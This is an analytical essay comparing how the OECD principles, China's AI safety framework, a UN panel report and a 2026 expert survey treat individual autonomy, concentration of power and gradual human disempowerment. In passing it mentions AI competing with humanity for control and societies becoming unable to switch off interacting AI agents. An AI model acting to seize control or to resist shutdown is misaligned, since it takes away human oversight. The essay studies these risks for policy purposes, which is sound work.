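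The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the "autonomy of individuals" beside values such as dignity and privacy in its non-binding AI Principles. When governments revised the principles in May 2024, they replaced a reference to "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the phrase that the EU's expert group had used in 2019. Under the principles, this is a safeguard that organisations should build into their use of AI, for example against misuse, so "agency" here means the ability to step in when a system goes wrong.

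China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, puts more weight on control than on autonomy. It adds a principle on preventing loss of control and lists the long-term risk that AI might compete with humanity for control. That risk concerns humanity as a whole, but it involves AI actively taking control rather than people gradually giving it up. The framework treats effects on employment and dependence on humanlike chatbots as separate risks.

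The distinction matters because a person's autonomy and a people's power can move in opposite directions. A textile worker in 1890 had little autonomy, since the mill set her hours and could fine her for talking, but she and her colleagues could stop production together. A citizen of a rich, automated state might have plenty of free time, reliable information and a generous public income, but be unable to withhold anything the government needs. The citizen would score much higher on a survey of individual autonomy.

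### Autonomy in the UN panel's report

The United Nations panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has a section titled "Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety", but the text of that section never uses the word "autonomy". The panel discusses languages that AI models handle badly, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, AI companions, and chatbots that people consult about their mental health. It reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. The panel comes closest to discussing autonomy when it warns that chatbots designed to hold users' attention can encourage overreliance and make people easier to manipulate.

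The section goes beyond individual users on one point. The panel wants to correct imbalances in who develops, owns and governs AI, so that models serve more of the world's languages and cultures. That concern is about whose culture AI reflects, whereas Kulveit and colleagues ask how much culture people will still make. A model that wrote excellent songs in 7,000 languages would largely meet the panel's concern, but it could also lead people to write fewer songs themselves.

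Elsewhere in the report, the UN panel counts workers' autonomy as part of a good job. It also considers computing power within a country's borders increasingly necessary for that country's "autonomy, leverage and national security". The panel also discusses the agency of AI systems, and says that giving them more of it increases the risk of losing control of them.

The panel's concern for national autonomy comes closest to a claim about a people's power. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Its suggestions include local data centres, programmes to keep skilled people, and models that countries can download and run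 themselves, so that a foreign supplier cannot cut them off.

In this account, a whole country loses influence to foreign companies and governments, and the remedies return that influence to the country's own government and industry, but not necessarily to its population. When Saudi Arabia completed its takeover of the oil company Aramco from American owners in 1980, the kingdom gained control of its main source of income, but ordinary Saudis did not gain a say over the king. A national AI system could likewise free a government from depending on foreign suppliers and also on its own clerks and tax officials.

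The panel calls the path from individual people's use of AI to effects on society, such as lower civic participation, "poorly understood", and says that studies capture snapshots but not the cumulative course of events. This is more neutral than "highly speculative", the phrase in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But the path starts with individuals using AI. An employer or a treasury that stops needing people can also affect citizens who have never used a chatbot, and the panel does not list this possibility among the gaps in the evidence.

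### When some people gain the power that others lose

The United Nations panel's main political warning is that if only a few companies and countries have advanced AI, authoritarians could find it easier to take control, and this could "undermine democratic accountability". The panel reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and that private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Those companies therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and who may use a model.

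The panel adds that governments and businesses can use AI to monitor whole populations, and that AI can produce persuasive messages at scale. In one laboratory study it cites, a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters' attitudes by up to 25 percentage points. The figures on computing power and models show who could abuse AI, and the laboratory result shows what one tool can do under favourable conditions. Neither measures how much accountability any country has already lost.

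This is a claim about collective power, because citizens lose the ability to hold their rulers to account, which no individual could have had alone. It differs from gradual disempowerment in who gains the lost power. When power becomes concentrated, a company's owners or a ruling party gain what citizens lose, and they could in principle give it back. Under gradual disempowerment, there may be nobody who gains it, because competition may also push owners and ministers to leave decisions to AI. In the extreme case, no group of people could reverse the process.

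Concentration of power and the replacement of workers can each happen without the other. If every tax office in a country used one company's software, that company would have great power over the government, even though the government still depended on taxes from people's wages. If 500 small AI companies competed fiercely and none had any political influence, employers might still replace most of their staff with AI.

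A remedy for concentrated power can speed up the replacement of people. Suppose one company dominates AI bookkeeping and charges €30,000 a year for a system that does one bookkeeper's work. Firms that pay a bookkeeper €40,000 have a reason to switch, but firms that pay €25,000 do not. A competition authority then splits the company into ten rivals, and the price falls to €5,000. No supplier is powerful any more, but the firms that pay €25,000 now have a reason to replace their bookkeepers too. Splitting the company might still be right, because it would benefit customers and make political capture harder. But an official who measured success only by the number of suppliers would miss the effect on workers' bargaining power.

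Each danger can also make the other worse. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI can do their work, a smaller group can hold power for longer, so concentrated power could become permanent once people are no longer needed. A small group that already controls the AI may also see little reason to keep people in jobs that give them leverage.

The panel comes close to describing this mechanism when it discusses taxes. It says governments that depend on taxing wages could face "fiscal concerns" if AI shifts production from workers to capital owned by a few companies. It also cites a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold, wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero.

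The panel's scenario suggests that governments could solve the fiscal problem, a possible shortage of revenue. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60. After full automation it produces 1,000 units, of which workers receive 50. A 20% tax on the other 950 units would raise 190 units, more than three times what all workers used to earn. The government would have ample revenue but would depend on its citizens for very little of it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about that lack of dependence.

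### What the Delphi experts rated

A survey of experts treats loss of agency and concentration of power as separate risks, so it should be possible to compare them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's anonymous ratings and reasons. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The study is not an official document, and only 12 of the participants worked for governments.

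The experts considered 24 risks and rated the severity of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

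"Power centralization", meaning the concentration of power and resources among those with powerful AI, was one of the five most severe risks. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new measures and an 11% chance with them. Of all participants, 23.5% chose it as one of up to three risks that concerned them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

"Loss of human agency and autonomy" ranked lower. It was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns, although 127 participants reported expertise in it, compared with 80 for power centralization. With practical measures in place, its average chance of catastrophic harm was between 5% and 10%. (All 24 risks were above 5% in that case, and the five above 10% did not include this one.)

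These percentages are a weak guide to how likely a catastrophe is. The experts gave even exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups more than a 5% chance of causing one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, provided that everyone who rated a risk understood it the same way.

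The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for addressing each risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, explains that "responsibility" combined three questions: who should lead the response, who has the skills and resources for it, and who contributes to the harm. For nearly all risks, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI, and for most risks they assigned the same to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered members of the public among the most vulnerable but assigned them little responsibility.

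Written comments on the loss of agency show less agreement. One expert held developers primarily responsible because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. Another held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn when not to delegate. Either view could be right about a chatbot that makes too many of someone's personal decisions, but neither works well when an employer replaces its staff with obedient, well-designed AI, because the employer makes the choice and the staff may never have used the system.

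### One rating for several harms

The category's definition makes it easy to confuse a person's autonomy with a people's power. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions in ways that reduce human control. As a result, people may end up "feeling disempowered", losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The first is a feeling, and the other two are mostly losses to an individual, much like the "situational disempowerment" that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude.

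Feeling disempowered is a poor sign of how much influence people have. Voters may feel powerless after losing an election in which every vote counted, and people with generous public incomes and helpful AI assistants may feel content as their influence disappears. The definition the experts read referred to people "feeling disempowered", but MIT shortened this on the study's website to AI "leaving people disempowered". Someone who read only the website could think that the experts had rated an actual loss of power.

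The comments that Saeri and colleagues published suggest that the experts had very different harms in mind:

- One was thinking of people who rely on AI for emotional support, and feared more suicides, especially among the young.
- Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and could no longer switch them off.
- A third imagined people leaving decisions to tools owned by two companies, whose owners would gain influence. Saeri and colleagues print this comment under both loss of agency and power centralization.
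- A fourth cited "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in" to justify a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures and 5% with practical ones.

Only the fourth of these comments names the 2025 idea of gradual disempowerment. Its 10% is one expert's estimate, not the group's, and the expert was not rating gradual disempowerment alone, since the same comment begins with losses of more than $10,000 from careless uses of AI.

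A minister who sees only the experts' average estimate cannot tell which of these harms they had in mind. Suppose 80 of 100 experts think of unhealthy dependence on chatbots and give catastrophe a 4% chance, while the other 20 think of a whole population losing its influence and give it 24%. The average is 8%, the same as if all 100 had thought of chatbots and answered 8%.

Another problem is that the experts estimated harm by 2030, but gradual disempowerment might take decades. Someone who thought it likely by 2060 could give it a low rating without contradicting themselves. The expert who worried about interacting agents chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because the next five years might offer the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes, a reason that an estimate of harm by 2030 can't reflect.

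The severity scale also has no category for a slow loss of influence. Its ten kinds of harm include deaths, financial losses and violations of privacy. The closest is damage to "democratic norms", whose highest level is global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in". That level describes some people ruling others, and an expert would have to stretch it to cover a democracy whose institutions no longer needed its citizens. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change.

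The study's best account of the 2025 argument is in its own discussion of the results. According to that discussion, which cites Kulveit and colleagues, power is distributed as it is today because institutions need people, and checks such as strikes and voting may weaken as AI removes that need. This account includes the third element, which is missing from the passages that cite the same paper in the Singapore Consensus and the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

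But Saeri and colleagues use the argument to help explain why some risks, including power centralization and inequality, remain serious even with practical measures. They do not connect it to the human agency category. Some experts may therefore have counted people's declining usefulness under power centralization and others under loss of agency, in which case neither rating measures it.

A future survey could ask three separate questions about the next several decades. Will many people leave personal decisions to AI and regret it? Will a small group control most governments? Could a government ignore a general strike and still collect most of its revenue and provide services? An expert could reasonably answer yes to any one and no to the other two.
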